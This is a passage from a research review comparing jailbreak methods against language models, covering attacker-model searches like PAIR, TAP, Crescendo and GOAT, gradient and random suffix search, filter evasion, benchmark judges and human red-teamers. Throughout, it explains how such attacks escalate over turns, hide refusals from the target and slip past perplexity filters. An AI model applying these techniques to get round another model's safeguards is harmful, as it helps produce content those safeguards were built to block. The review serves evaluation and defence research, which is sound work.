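GPT-4 both guided the search and decided whether it had succeeded, which could inflate the rates. The researchers also labelled the replies by hand, without knowing which method had produced them, and found a similar pattern. Filtering GPT-4's replies with Llama Guard did little to stop TAP, which still succeeded on 84% of requests.

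They then removed one part of TAP at a time, using GPT-4 Turbo as the target. Without branching, the success rate fell from 84% to 48%, even though they ran the search 40 times per request and counted the request as a success if any run worked. Without the off-topic check, TAP sent more than twice as many prompts to the target (55.4 on average) but succeeded on only 72% of requests. Off-topic prompts could fill all ten places at the end of a round and push out the useful ones.

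Llama 2 is an exception to the general advantage of readable attacks. Mehrotra and colleagues list a 54% success rate for GCG on the 7B model, a figure they took from Chao and colleagues, and 4% for TAP. On JailbreakBench, with Llama Guard as judge, GCG reached only 2%. Depending on the requests and judge, GCG either far outperforms the attacker models on Llama 2 or fails along with them.

### Spreading the attack over a conversation

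PAIR and TAP try to get the whole harmful answer from one self-contained prompt. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes Crescendo, in which the attacker begins with a harmless question on a related topic and moves towards the forbidden request in small steps, each building on the target's last reply.

They first carried it out by hand. With at most four attempts per task, they succeeded in 69 of 70 combinations of chat system and task, although a separate filter blocked the output in two of these. They then automated the method with GPT-4 as the attacker. GPT-4's instructions describe the strategy and include examples of earlier successes. At each turn, it also receives its past questions, summaries of the replies and a judge's estimate of progress.

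A second check looks for refusals. When it finds one, the software deletes the question from the target's conversation but keeps it in the attacker's record. The attacker model can then learn from the refusal, while the target continues without the refusal in its context. This probably matters a lot, because a model that has begun to refuse tends to keep refusing. The software allows ten deletions and ten turns per conversation.

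To see why gradual steps help, Russinovich and colleagues analyzed a three-question conversation with Llama 2 70B that ended in a request for profanity. They estimated compliance from the probability that the reply would begin with an agreeable word. The final question had a 99.9% chance of compliance after both earlier questions, but 17.3% without the first. When the final question named the forbidden content instead of referring back to the model's own text, the chance fell below 1%. This is one mild example on one model, but it suggests that the target's own replies account for much of the attack's success.

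On 50 AdvBench requests, with ten attempts each, Crescendo succeeded in 56.2% of attempts on GPT-4 and PAIR in 40.0%. Crescendo succeeded at least once on 98% of the requests and PAIR on 76%. The gap was wider on Gemini Pro, where Crescendo succeeded in 82.6% of attempts and PAIR in 33.0%. Purpura and colleagues point out that a model with little or no memory of the conversation is harder to attack with Crescendo. Researchers still use Crescendo as a standard attack, sometimes with tighter limits. For example, *PsychoPass* (2026) allows it eight turns and two deletions.

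Crescendo gives the attacker model one strategy. *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues at Meta, 2024) presents the Generative Offensive Agent Tester (GOAT), which gives the model seven tactics to choose from and combine. Some specify how the reply should open, some hide the request among harmless ones, and others place it in a fictional setting. At each turn the attacker model writes an observation about the target's last reply, a thought about progress, a strategy, and a message, which is the only part the target sees.

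In GOAT, the attacker model assesses its own progress during the conversation, without a separate judge. With ten conversations of at most five turns per request, it succeeded on 97% of JailbreakBench requests against Llama 3.1 8B and 88% against GPT-4 Turbo. It beat Crescendo on every model tested, and both attacks used the same attacker model. However, the five-turn limit favours GOAT, since Crescendo needs more turns to build up.

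### Reasoning models as attackers

In all these methods, researchers supply a procedure and the attacker model fills in the details. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) examines how much of that procedure a recent reasoning model still needs. The target receives the attacker's messages but not its reasoning.

"Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents" used DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B as attackers against nine targets, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. Each conversation lasted ten turns, and the attacker's system prompt contained one of 70 harmful requests. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 scored every reply from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for detailed instructions that a layperson could follow. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also both an attacker and a target, and Grok 3 was also a target.

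The headline success rate of 97.14% is the share of requests, 68 of 70, for which at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced a reply with the maximum score. Each pairing ran for ten turns, so each request had 360 chances to produce such a reply. The share of individual replies that reached the maximum was far lower, from 2.31% for requests about drugs to 7.89% for cybercrime.

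The results varied widely by attacker and by target. DeepSeek-R1 got a maximum-score reply from at least one target for 90% of requests, Grok 3 Mini for 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash for 71% and Qwen3 235B for 13%. Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave a maximum-score reply to at least one attacker for 90% of requests, GPT-4o for 61%, o4-mini for 34% and Claude 4 Sonnet for 2.86% (two requests out of 70). The target's safety training evidently made as much difference as the choice of attacker.

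Two control experiments tested whether the attackers caused the harmful replies. When the researchers sent the requests directly to the targets, the average harm score stayed below 0.5. They also gave the attacker's instructions to DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason before answering but shares a base model with DeepSeek-R1. Only 4 of 900 replies received the maximum harm score. The researchers conclude that reasoning is essential to the attack, but one non-reasoning model is weak evidence for that. Reasoning is not sufficient, since Qwen3 235B, which does reason, had a lower average harm score than DeepSeek-V3.

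The attacking models also relied on their system prompt for part of their planning. It suggested persuasive strategies and explained how to handle refusals. When Hagendorff and colleagues replaced it with a bare instruction to jailbreak the target, the attack did not seem to work. Still, these models needed no search tree, no judge and no deletion of refusals. The researchers share the prompt and the requests only with people who apply for them, which makes the study harder to replicate than PAIR.

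In *ATTCK-R*, Rahman, Rohde and colleagues (2026) ran GALA, a multi-turn attack from 2025, with small open Qwen-3 models as attackers. It succeeded on 79% of JailbreakBench requests against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so newer targets remain vulnerable to this kind of attack. Adding a written safety prompt lowered that rate to 55%, and lowered the average across all nine targets and two benchmarks from 89.6% to 60.8%.

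Hagendorff and colleagues tried a similar defence, ending every incoming message with a fixed reminder to refuse. With DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker, only 5 of 900 messages then got a reply with the maximum score. This figure counts single messages, so it can't be compared directly with GALA's success rates. Neither result shows how well an attacker would do after adapting to the defence.

### Attackers that refuse, drift or repeat themselves

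An attacker model that has gone through safety training may refuse to write the attack. In tests by Chao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 succeeded as the attacker on 69% of requests, compared with 78% for the much smaller Vicuna and 88% for Mixtral. They suspected that GPT-3.5 did worse because of its safety training and errors in the format of its output. Pavlova and colleagues avoided the problem of refusals by using a model that Meta had trained to be helpful regardless of safety.

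More capable models still sometimes refuse to write attacks. When Rahman and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B as the attacker, it produced a usable attack for only 16% to 21% of requests, depending on the target. Only the Qwen-3 family, among the models they tried, complied consistently. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) found a similar difference between families when using reinforcement learning to train attackers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused about 25% of the time, while Qwen models did not refuse. DeepSeek-R1 would begin an attack but often withdrew on ethical grounds once it had succeeded. More capable attackers are often more successful when they comply, but whether they comply depends largely on what their developers trained them to refuse.

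TAP's off-topic check addresses drift. An attacker model can soften a request until the target agrees to it, but by then the answer is no longer harmful. Some reasoning models largely avoid this. Grok 3 Mini stayed on task through all ten turns and kept asking for more detail after a first success. Qwen3 235B often told the target what it was planning, or mixed up its role and began to argue for safety. GOAT's attacker sometimes made a related mistake, responding to a tactic's description instead of applying it.

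Attacker models also return to the same few tactics. Role-play accounted for 82 of PAIR's 88 successes on Vicuna, and GOAT's successful conversations with Llama 3.1 mostly opened with a hypothetical scenario. The reasoning models also relied heavily on a few tactics, using flattery or rapport-building in about 85% of messages and educational or research framings in 69%. They mostly followed the suggestions in their instructions, and Hagendorff and colleagues saw little additional creativity. Rahman and colleagues had an attacker record new tactics after each run. It found some that were not on the original list, but the number of new ones soon fell. This repetition helps defenders because a developer can train a model against a familiar tactic, as Anthropic apparently did with role-play in early versions of Claude.

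### Judges that accept harmless answers

Mistaking a harmless reply for a jailbreak does more damage in these attacks than in an ordinary test, because the judge's verdict can end the search. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority view of three people on 100 prompts and replies. GPT-4's verdicts matched the majority most often, 88% of the time, but it labelled 16% of the harmless replies as jailbreaks. Llama Guard mislabelled only 7% of the harmless replies but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard because it mislabelled so few harmless replies. Since it also misses many real jailbreaks, PAIR's published success rates may be too low.

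If a judge had a 7% error rate and its errors were independent, it would mark at least one of a target's 90 harmless replies as a success 99.9% of the time. Yet Llama Guard accepted none of Claude 2.1's replies across 100 requests. It evidently makes few mistakes on plain refusals, and its errors probably fall on replies that sound cooperative but contain nothing useful, the kind a persistent attacker tends to elicit.

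Success is even harder to judge when an attack spans a conversation. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) ran automated Crescendo against a model with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the internal states associated with harmful output. The scoring model counted 54.2% of attacks as successes, compared with an average of 3.8% for single-prompt attacks in earlier work. But the scoring model did not always apply the researchers' definition of success, so they carried out five attacks by hand to get reliable examples.

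Better judges have eased this problem, though not consistently. Rahman and colleagues compared judges by F1 score on 279 human-labelled conversations. F1 combines the share of violations a judge finds with the share of its flags that are correct. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b scored 86%, GPT-4o-mini 66% and Qwen-3-8B 62%. The best judge still had estimated error rates of about 12% for harmless conversations and 15% for harmful ones. On 100 replies, Hagendorff's three judges gave average scores very close to those of the researchers, but agreed only moderately with one another on the exact score.

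A more detailed definition of success can also exclude empty answers. *GPT-Red* (2026), which trains attackers by reinforcement learning, scores how close a reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. It rejects attacks that supply the forbidden content and ask only for a translation or other superficial change. None of these judges can establish that harmful instructions would work. Hagendorff and colleagues could check only some of the replies for accuracy, so even a reply with the maximum score may contain invented details.

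## Benchmark comparisons and what they hold equal

Researchers who publish a new attack usually choose their own requests, target models, rival attacks and judge. A benchmark removes some of the differences between experiments by running many attacks on the same requests and applying the same judge to every reply. The remaining differences can affect whether gradient search or an attacker model scores higher.

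### HarmBench

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier work. Nobody had standardized how many tokens the target model could write in its reply. This setting could change a success rate by up to 30% when the judge looked for stock refusal phrases. They fixed the length at 512 tokens and had every model pick its most likely token at each step. They also trained a classifier as the judge, and its verdicts matched human labels 93.2% of the time.

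They ran 18 attack methods on 33 models. These are some of the success rates on the benchmark's 200 self-contained requests:

| Target | GCG | PAIR | TAP | Human-written templates | Request alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 34.5% | 7.5% | 5.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 87.0% | 59.0% | 71.4% | 46.9% | 13.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 88.0% | 61.0% | 78.0% | 71.1% | 46.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 90.5% | 70.0% | 83.0% | 83.4% | 83.0% |
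| Zephyr 7B + R2D2 | 0.0% | 57.5% | 76.5% | 5.2% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 14.0% (transferred) | 38.5% | 43.7% | 3.9% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 21.0% (transferred) | 39.0% | 41.7% | 1.5% | 7.0% |
| Claude 2.1 | 1.1% (transferred) | 2.5% | 2.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

All of these models are now obsolete. For the closed models, the researchers used GCG suffixes made on Llama 2 and Vicuna.

The published averages for these requests are 69.1% for GCG, 55.3% for TAP and 47.5% for PAIR. But GCG's average covers only the 19 open models on which the researchers could run it, while the other two also include closed models that are hard to jailbreak, such as Claude. On the same 19 models, TAP averages 64.4% and PAIR 54.2%, which reduces GCG's lead over TAP from 14 points to 5. Much of the remaining lead comes from Llama 2, where GCG did several times better than TAP at every model size.

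The row marked R2D2 shows how easily a developer can change the ranking of attacks. In R2D2, a form of safety training devised by Mazeika and colleagues, GCG keeps attacking the model during training and the model learns to refuse despite the suffixes. GCG's success rate fell from 90.5% on ordinary Zephyr to zero on the R2D2 version, while TAP's fell only from 83.0% to 76.5%. The two attacks must exploit partly different weaknesses, since training against GCG left TAP almost as effective. GCG would rank last on a benchmark whose targets had all gone through such training.

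PAIR and TAP were probably weaker here than they could have been. To save money, the researchers replaced the closed models that these methods normally use as attackers or judges with Mixtral, an open model, and they acknowledged that this could make the attacks less effective. They also tested prompts that TAP had written to attack GPT-4, with GPT-4 also serving as the judge. On GPT-4 Turbo, those prompts succeeded 81.9% of the time, twice the rate of a TAP search run directly on that model with Mixtral as the judge. The two sets of prompts were also written for different target models, so the change of judge may not explain the whole gap.

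The human-written templates were a fixed set of prompts that users had shared online, similar to "Do Anything Now". Software pasted each request into them. On both versions of GPT-4, the templates did worse than the bare request, perhaps because OpenAI had trained its models to recognise such prompts. These figures measure how well old public jailbreaks still worked. They are weak evidence of how well a person could do by reading a refusal and trying something else, and even weaker evidence of how well hundreds of such people could do by pooling their attempts in a contest.

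In HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues also found no relation between size and resistance to attack within six families of models, which ranged from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The differences between families were large, which again suggests that training affects resistance.

### Seventeen attacks on nine models

*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the comparison of 17 jailbreak methods that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined by repeating its requests 50 times. Chu, Liu and colleagues wrote or selected 160 requests in 16 categories, based on the usage policies of five AI providers. Attacks that revise a prompt with the help of another model could make up to 50 changes per request, and GCG ran for its usual 500 steps. GPT-4 Turbo judged the replies.

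The published averages put the attacker models ahead this time, with 65% for TAP, 64% for PAIR and 57% for GCG. Like HarmBench's averages, they cover different sets of models for different attacks, but here that puts GCG at a disadvantage. GCG ran only on the five open models, while PAIR and TAP also ran on four hosted ones, including DeepSeek-V3, where PAIR reached 92%. On the five open models, GCG and TAP both average 57% and PAIR averages 53%.

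Even these rates overstate what the attacks achieved. With no attack at all, the requests succeeded 42% of the time, and the figure depended heavily on the category:

| Category | Request alone | Average over the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal activities | 3% | 42% |
| Terrorist content | 8% | 37% |
| Malicious software | 15% | 47% |
| Political activities | 86% | 70% |
| AI usage disclosure | 94% | 67% |

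In the last two categories, the average attack made the models less likely to comply. A model that would answer a fairly harmless question may refuse once someone wraps it in a suspicious prompt or encodes it in a way the model can't read. Averaging over all 16 categories mixes this effect with real jailbreaks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) avoids part of the problem by measuring how far an attack lowers a system's safety below its own baseline.

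An attack that Chu and colleagues call LAA had the highest success rate, ahead of GCG and the attacks that use an attacker model. It succeeded on 87% of requests on average and on all of them with DeepSeek-V3. LAA adds a suffix to a long template written by a person and improves the suffix by random search, keeping each change that makes the opening the attacker wants in the reply more probable. It needs token probabilities but no gradients.

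LAA's prompts were also among the easiest to block. Prompt-Guard, a small classifier from Meta that detects attack prompts, cut LAA's success rate to zero. Chu and colleagues tested eight such defences, and with all eight combined, PAIR still succeeded on 16% of requests and TAP on 19%, but GCG on only 2%. They conclude that diverse, natural prompts are more durable than ones derived from a known template, and advise researchers to give template-based search less priority.

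The experiment doesn't fully support that advice, because none of the attackers tried to get past the defences. A perplexity filter alone cut GCG's success rate from 57% to 9%, but GCG's suffixes weren't optimised to pass it. The test shows how recognisable each attack's usual prompts are. Comparing the methods themselves would require adapting every attack to the filter.

### Holding fluency equal

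In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko and colleagues (2024) held several popular attacks to the same limit on how unusual a prompt may be, and adapted each attack to look for jailbreaks within that limit.

Their measure of unusualness doesn't need a neural network. A bigram is a pair of neighbouring tokens, and a bigram model estimates how probable token b is after token a by counting:

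p(b | a) = (number of times a is followed by b) ÷ (number of times a occurs)

The counts come from a collection of a trillion tokens of text. Perplexity then has the same form as before, except that each token's probability depends only on the token just before it:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | xᵢ₋₁))

In an invented example, a text has five pairs of tokens, and the second token in each pair has a probability of 1 in 100, so the perplexity is 100. If that probability falls to 1 in a million for one pair, the perplexity rises to 631. A prompt is allowed if its perplexity is below a threshold that nearly all ordinary prompts fall under.

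Counting bigrams has two advantages over the neural perplexity filters described earlier. The limit is the same whichever model is under attack, and anyone can look up which pair of tokens made a prompt fail. Boreiko and colleagues used these lookups to examine successful jailbreaks and found that they relied on rare bigrams, including some that never occur in ordinary text and others typical of Reddit posts or computer code.

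They also measured each attack's computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are basic arithmetic steps. A gradient step and a prompt written by an attacker model have little in common, but both can be measured in FLOPs. However, the attacks had different stopping rules, so the researchers did not give every attack the same amount of computation.

With the attacks adapted to the limit, the average success rates over the target models were:

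| Attack | How it finds prompts | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PRS | Random search for a suffix inside a ready-made template | 82% |
| GCG | Gradient search for a suffix | 24% |
| PAIR | An attacker model rewrites the prompt | 13% |

Boreiko and colleagues conclude that discrete optimization attacks, which search over tokens, clearly outperform attacks based on language models. They also report lower success rates against modern safety-trained models than earlier papers did.

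This comparison is the strongest evidence in favour of search, because search did better even though every attack had to pass a filter. That counters the usual objection to GCG, that it wins only by producing gibberish any filter would catch. The filter should have hurt the search methods most, because an attacker model writes ordinary sentences anyway.

The size of the lead is harder to interpret. PRS, which Chu and colleagues call LAA, uses a template written by a person who understood what makes models comply, and the random search only adds a suffix. GCG also searches for a suffix, with the help of gradients, yet it succeeded less than a third as often. The template is the most obvious explanation for that gap. Without it, the comparison between search and an attacker model is 24% against 13%. The 82% for PRS is therefore better evidence for combining human insight with a large search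 than for search alone.

The bigram limit is also a loose definition of fluency. It checks only neighbouring tokens, so a string can pass if each pair is plausible, even if the whole makes no sense. A stricter filter could reject some of these strings, or recognise a well-known template, as Prompt-Guard did. The results show that search can get past safety training while keeping a prompt's overall perplexity within a limit that nearly all ordinary prompts meet. They don't establish how well it would work against a provider that combines several kinds of filter.

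### Access, settings and cost

GCG and PRS use the probability that the target model gives to the wanted opening, while PAIR uses only the target's reply. Benchmark results on open models therefore reflect differences in both the attack method and the information available to it. On closed models, PAIR has the advantage because it can adapt to the actual target's replies, while GCG has to rely on suffixes made on other models. HarmBench's figures for GPT-4 and Vicuna therefore compare the attacks under different conditions, and an average across the two models doesn't show how the attacks compare under either condition.

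An attack's settings can affect a comparison as much as its access to the target model. Nguyen and colleagues compared two simple attacks on Vicuna, using a language model as the judge. Rewriting has the target model itself rephrase the request over several rounds, while DeepInception puts the request inside layers of science fiction. Rewriting led by 32 percentage points when it was allowed up to 25 responses and DeepInception one, but trailed by 50 when each was allowed at most five. The researchers also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, which may explain part of the change.

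A benchmark has to choose such settings for every method, and the defaults in the published code may suit one target much better than another. To make these choices consistent, *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) uses language models to turn attack papers into code that runs in a common framework, with the same requests, procedures and judging for every attack. *Claudini* (2026) controls computation more strictly, giving 33 earlier search methods the same number of FLOPs and the same suffix length, but it includes no prompts written by attacker models.

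Comparisons of the attacks' efficiency depend on the unit of measurement. In the PAIR paper, PAIR's advantage over GCG was far smaller in time than in queries. Chu and colleagues found an even smaller difference in time. On the five open models, GCG took an average of 36 hours to work through 160 requests and PAIR took 13. Those times depend partly on how fast other companies' servers responded, and they include failures, which the PAIR paper left out.

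Attacks can also be compared by how much money they cost. Another thousand GCG candidates cost very little on hardware the attacker already owns, while someone running PAIR against a hosted model pays for every message to the attacker, target and judge models. An attacker with a spare GPU and one with a stolen account could therefore reasonably prefer different methods, even if they agreed on all the success rates.

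### How a judge can reverse a ranking

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six widely used judges on the same replies, with human labels as the reference. Five of the judges are prompts for a language model, and Mu ran them on the same Qwen model so that only the prompts differed. The sixth, HarmBench's judge, is a separate classifier.

One of the two datasets contains 330 replies from GPT-4o mini to eight kinds of attack, including PAIR and Crescendo. None of the replies is a refusal, but the human labellers counted only 73 as successful jailbreaks. Mu's figures imply that the judge from JailbreakBench identified about 55 of those 73 (75%) and wrongly counted about 30 of the other 257 (12%) as successful.

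Those error rates can change which of two attacks appears stronger. Suppose each attack gets one reply to each of 100 requests, and the judge never mistakes a plain refusal for a jailbreak. One is a suffix attack, which either works or is refused. The other uses an attacker model, which gets the target to answer every time, but most of the answers are useless.

| | Suffix attack | Attacker model |
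|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 20 | 16 |
| Plain refusals | 80 | 0 |
| Cooperative but useless replies | 0 | 84 |
| Harmful replies that the judge finds | 15 | 12 |
| Useless replies that the judge accepts | 0 | 10 |
| Measured success rate | 15% | 22% |

The suffix attack is really the better one, by 20 to 16, but the benchmark reports the opposite. If h is the number of harmful replies and c the number of cooperative but useless ones, then

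measured successes = 0.75·h + 0.12·c

This judge's scoring gives the suffix attack three points for its four extra successes. It also gives the attacker model enough points for twenty-five useless replies to erase that lead. Testing more requests wouldn't correct the comparison, because the judge's error is systematic.

A more accurate judge reduces the problem. The most accurate one in Mu's test, JADES, splits each request into smaller questions and checks how well the reply answers each one. On the same dataset, it caught about 92% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly accepted 3.9% of the other replies. In the invented example, it would give both attacks about 18%, so the scores would not show the difference between them but would not reverse it either. JADES came first on both of Mu's datasets, though it may have had a small advantage because the researchers who developed it also made the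 other dataset.

Chu and colleagues' judge instructions were among the less accurate in Mu's comparison. Their judge counts a relevant reply that shows willingness to help as a success, even if the reply is incomplete or fictional. The 42% success rate for bare requests may therefore be partly due to a lenient judge as well as mild requests.

Nguyen and colleagues observed a reversal between GCG and PAIR in practice. These are their averages over Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, with 50 requests each:

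| Judge | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| No stock refusal phrase in the reply | 91% | 66% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 46% | 21% |
| Language model that rates specificity and persuasiveness | 21% | 27% |

PAIR comfortably beats GCG under two of the judges and loses to it under the third. On Llama 2, PAIR's success rate falls from 88% when the judge is the list of phrases to 8% when it is the language model. Most of Llama 2's replies to PAIR evidently avoided a stock refusal without giving a specific, convincing answer. GCG's lead under the third judge is only 9 cases out of 150, so it could be chance. It is more notable that GCG did as well as PAIR under that judge, since it ran for half the usual number of steps and submitted one response per request, while the judges saw the best of three from PAIR.

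A stricter judge is not always more accurate. The trained classifier counted no successes for DeepInception, while the language model counted 37%. The classifier may have missed harmful content inside a story, or the language model may have mistaken fiction for instructions. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for these replies, so they could not tell which judge was wrong.

### Compliance and usefulness

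Some disagreements between judges come from different definitions of success. HarmBench counts a reply as a success if the model clearly tried to do what the request asked, even if the code it wrote would not run. Mazeika and colleagues chose this definition to separate a model's willingness from its ability. It suits a test of safety training, which is meant to prevent the attempt. But a weak model that agrees to every request and gets the answers wrong is less dangerous than the attack success rate against it suggests.

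StrongREJECT, a scoring method from 2024, gives more weight to the content of the answer. A language model decides whether the reply is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0), then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. With s and c for the two ratings, the score is

z = (1 − r) · (s + c − 2) ÷ 8

Under StrongREJECT, any refusal scores 0, and a fully specific and convincing answer scores 1. A vague but confident answer, with specificity s = 1 and convincingness c = 4, scores 0.375. Nguyen and colleagues used the StrongREJECT instructions for their third judge and counted scores above 0.5 as successes, so this answer would count as a failure. In Mu's comparison, StrongREJECT had the second-highest agreement with human labels, after JADES.

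But a convincing answer can still be false, and a judge that doesn't know the subject may not notice. In 2025, Nikolić and colleagues coined the term "jailbreak tax" for the loss of accuracy that a jailbreak can cause. To avoid needing an expert judge, they trained models to refuse questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, and checked whether the jailbroken models still got them right.

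A benchmark that only counts how often the target agrees to a request treats all of its replies as equal, even though each family of attack changes the prompt in a way that can affect the reply. An attacker model may soften the request or bury it in a story, and the target may then respond to the story instead. A gradient-based suffix leaves the request intact but adds twenty tokens of noise, which can make the reply ramble. When an attack encodes the request or translates it into a rare language, the target has to decode or translate it as well as answer it.

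## Human conversations against six automated attacks

HarmBench's only human attacks were old templates. Later in 2024, Scale AI, a company that tests models for AI developers, used experienced testers to attack models in live conversation and ran six automated attacks on the same requests. Li, Han and colleagues (2024) report in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* that the testers succeeded far more often than all six automated attacks combined. The models are now out of date, but experiments that include people, gradient search and an attacker model are still rare.

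### The testers, the programs and the targets

The requests were the 240 in HarmBench's test set that do not concern copyright. The targets were four versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each with a different defence:

- RR (representation rerouting) is the circuit-breaker defence described earlier. When it triggers, the output often turns into gibberish.
- LAT (latent adversarial training) disturbs the model's internal states during training and teaches it to behave safely anyway.
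- DERTA trains the model to refuse at later points in an answer as well as at the start.
- CYGNET, a closed product of the company Gray Swan AI, also uses circuit breaking.

Li, Han and colleagues left out defences that train against one particular attack, such as R2D2, which trains against GCG. They also added no perplexity filters or other guards.

At least six testers worked on each defence, and most of them had tested three or more leading models before release. They saw only the model's replies, but they could send any number of messages and set the temperature to 0, 0.5 or 1. Each request went through up to four stages:

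1. One tester tried for at most 30 minutes and rated the result as failed, partly successful or fully successful.
2. If the result was partly successful, a second tester started from scratch without seeing the first attempt.
3. A reviewer checked each full success against HarmBench's definition. If the reviewer rejected it, a third tester started again, and a second reviewer checked that attempt.
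4. GPT-4o judged the approved jailbreaks, and the researchers discarded any that it rejected.

A single request could therefore take up 90 minutes of testing by three people.

The six automated attacks were GCG, PAIR, AutoPrompt, AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer and Zero-Shot. AutoPrompt is a gradient method that predates GCG. AutoDAN evolves readable prompts from existing ones, GPTFuzzer has a language model vary human-written templates, and Zero-Shot has a language model write prompts without feedback from the target. All six used HarmBench's default settings and put the whole attack into one message. The researchers also computed a combined rate, which counts a request as broken if any of the six attacks broke it.

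The judging was somewhat stricter for the human testers. An automated jailbreak had to pass checks by GPT-4o and one person, while a tester's jailbreak had to pass checks by the tester, a reviewer and GPT-4o. GPT-4o rejected between 6% and 12% of the successes that reviewers had approved.

### People beat both GCG and PAIR

On the three defences that the researchers could attack by every method, the success rates were:

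| Defence | Human testers | GCG | PAIR | All six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 2.9% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 2.9% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 29.6% | 68.3% |

Three defences and 240 requests gave 720 chances to succeed. The percentages imply that the testers succeeded 516 times and the six programs together 208 times.

PAIR writes in natural language, as the human attackers did, but it did no better than GCG's numerical search. Each succeeded 98 times out of 720. PAIR was slightly ahead on RR and LAT, by 13 requests to 7 and 14 to 7, and GCG was ahead on DERTA by 84 to 71. People did far better than both programs, but the experiment gives no reason to rank natural language above numerical search, or attacker models above gradients. HarmBench's default attacker model, Mixtral, may again have weakened PAIR.

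On DERTA, no single automated attack succeeded on more than 35% of requests, but together the six succeeded on 68%, so they must have succeeded on partly different requests. Combining them closed much of the gap with the human testers on DERTA. It made little difference on RR and LAT, because all six attacks failed on almost every request.

CYGNET has to be considered separately because it is closed and Li, Han and colleagues ran no automated attacks on it. Their testers broke it on 169 requests, or 70.4%, while the paper that introduced CYGNET reports 0% for GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN on the same requests. The two experiments may have used different system prompts, so these figures are not strictly comparable. The 70.4% excludes 17 requests that the testers broke only by continuing after the circuit breaker had triggered, which Gray Swan's API allowed but its chat website did not.

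CYGNET held up better than RR against automated attacks, but the human testers broke it more often. A developer who chose between them based on the automated results would probably have picked the one that was weaker against people.

### Recovering unlearned knowledge

In a second experiment, Li, Han and colleagues tested machine unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model instead of teaching it to refuse. They applied an unlearning method called RMU to the same Llama model and asked it 43 open-ended questions about biology with possible weapons uses.

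The testers had no technical training in biosecurity and found 30 minutes too short. The researchers let them choose their questions and take as long as they liked, up to 240 hours in total. The testers got answers to about 17 more questions than the best automated attack and 11 more than all six attacks together. Their success rate was still lower than against any of the HarmBench defences. The researchers suspect that an attacker needs some expertise to extract such technical knowledge.

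The result shows that much of the knowledge was still in the model after unlearning, and that the automated attacks missed a good deal of it. It does not measure efficiency, because the testing totaled more than five and a half hours per question.

### How the testers worked

Successful attacks took an average of 12.6 minutes on DERTA, 13.9 on RR, 16.5 on CYGNET and 17.3 on LAT. RR was the hardest defence to break, yet successful attacks on it were the second fastest. These averages exclude every request on which a tester ran out of time, so they are a poor measure of how hard a defence is to break.

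The testers labelled each success with its main tactic, from a list that Scale AI had built up over dozens of commercial projects. The categories are direct request, echoing, injection, obfuscation, output format, request framing and "hidden intention streamline", a gradual approach like Crescendo's. Hidden intention streamline, obfuscation and direct requests each worked against all four defences.

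In an optional survey, several testers said they changed their approach to suit the defence. One had relied on a particular tactic against CYGNET, found it almost useless against LAT and worked out another that succeeded there. A tester of CYGNET had trouble at first but found the work increasingly easy after discovering what kind of request got through. The survey is informal, but it suggests that the testers gained an advantage by learning from earlier requests, which the success rates don't show. They could not see one another's attempts, but about six people shared 240 requests, so each may have attacked the same defence around 40 times. PAIR starts every request with no memory of earlier ones. A program could also learn across requests, and reusing an old suffix made GCG much faster in the experiments on Llama 2.

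In the survey, testers also complained that RR could produce gibberish in answer to harmless medical questions, and one said they would not want to use any of the models. A model that produces gibberish when a disease is mentioned will resist some attacks simply because it is less useful.

### Unequal conditions

Li, Han and colleagues warn against treating their table as a one-to-one comparison or as proof that human testing is superior. GCG and AutoPrompt could use the target's weights and gradients, which was an advantage, but most of the other differences between the human and automated attacks favoured the humans.

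One difference was cost. The researchers describe human testing as orders of magnitude more expensive than the automated attacks. A single 30-minute attempt at every request would take 120 hours of skilled work per defence, before any second attempts or reviews. The automated attacks did not have an equal budget, which could have paid for many more searches or a stronger attacker model.

The testers could also choose a higher temperature than HarmBench's usual setting of zero and try a failed request again. It is unclear how much this helped, and one tester of DERTA noticed no big difference between the settings.

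Programs were also bound to look weak against these defences, which the researchers chose partly because their developers had mostly shown that they withstood single-message automated attacks. The human testers could change their methods when they saw how a defence behaved, while the programs kept their default settings. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the defences had a gap than that no program could have found it.

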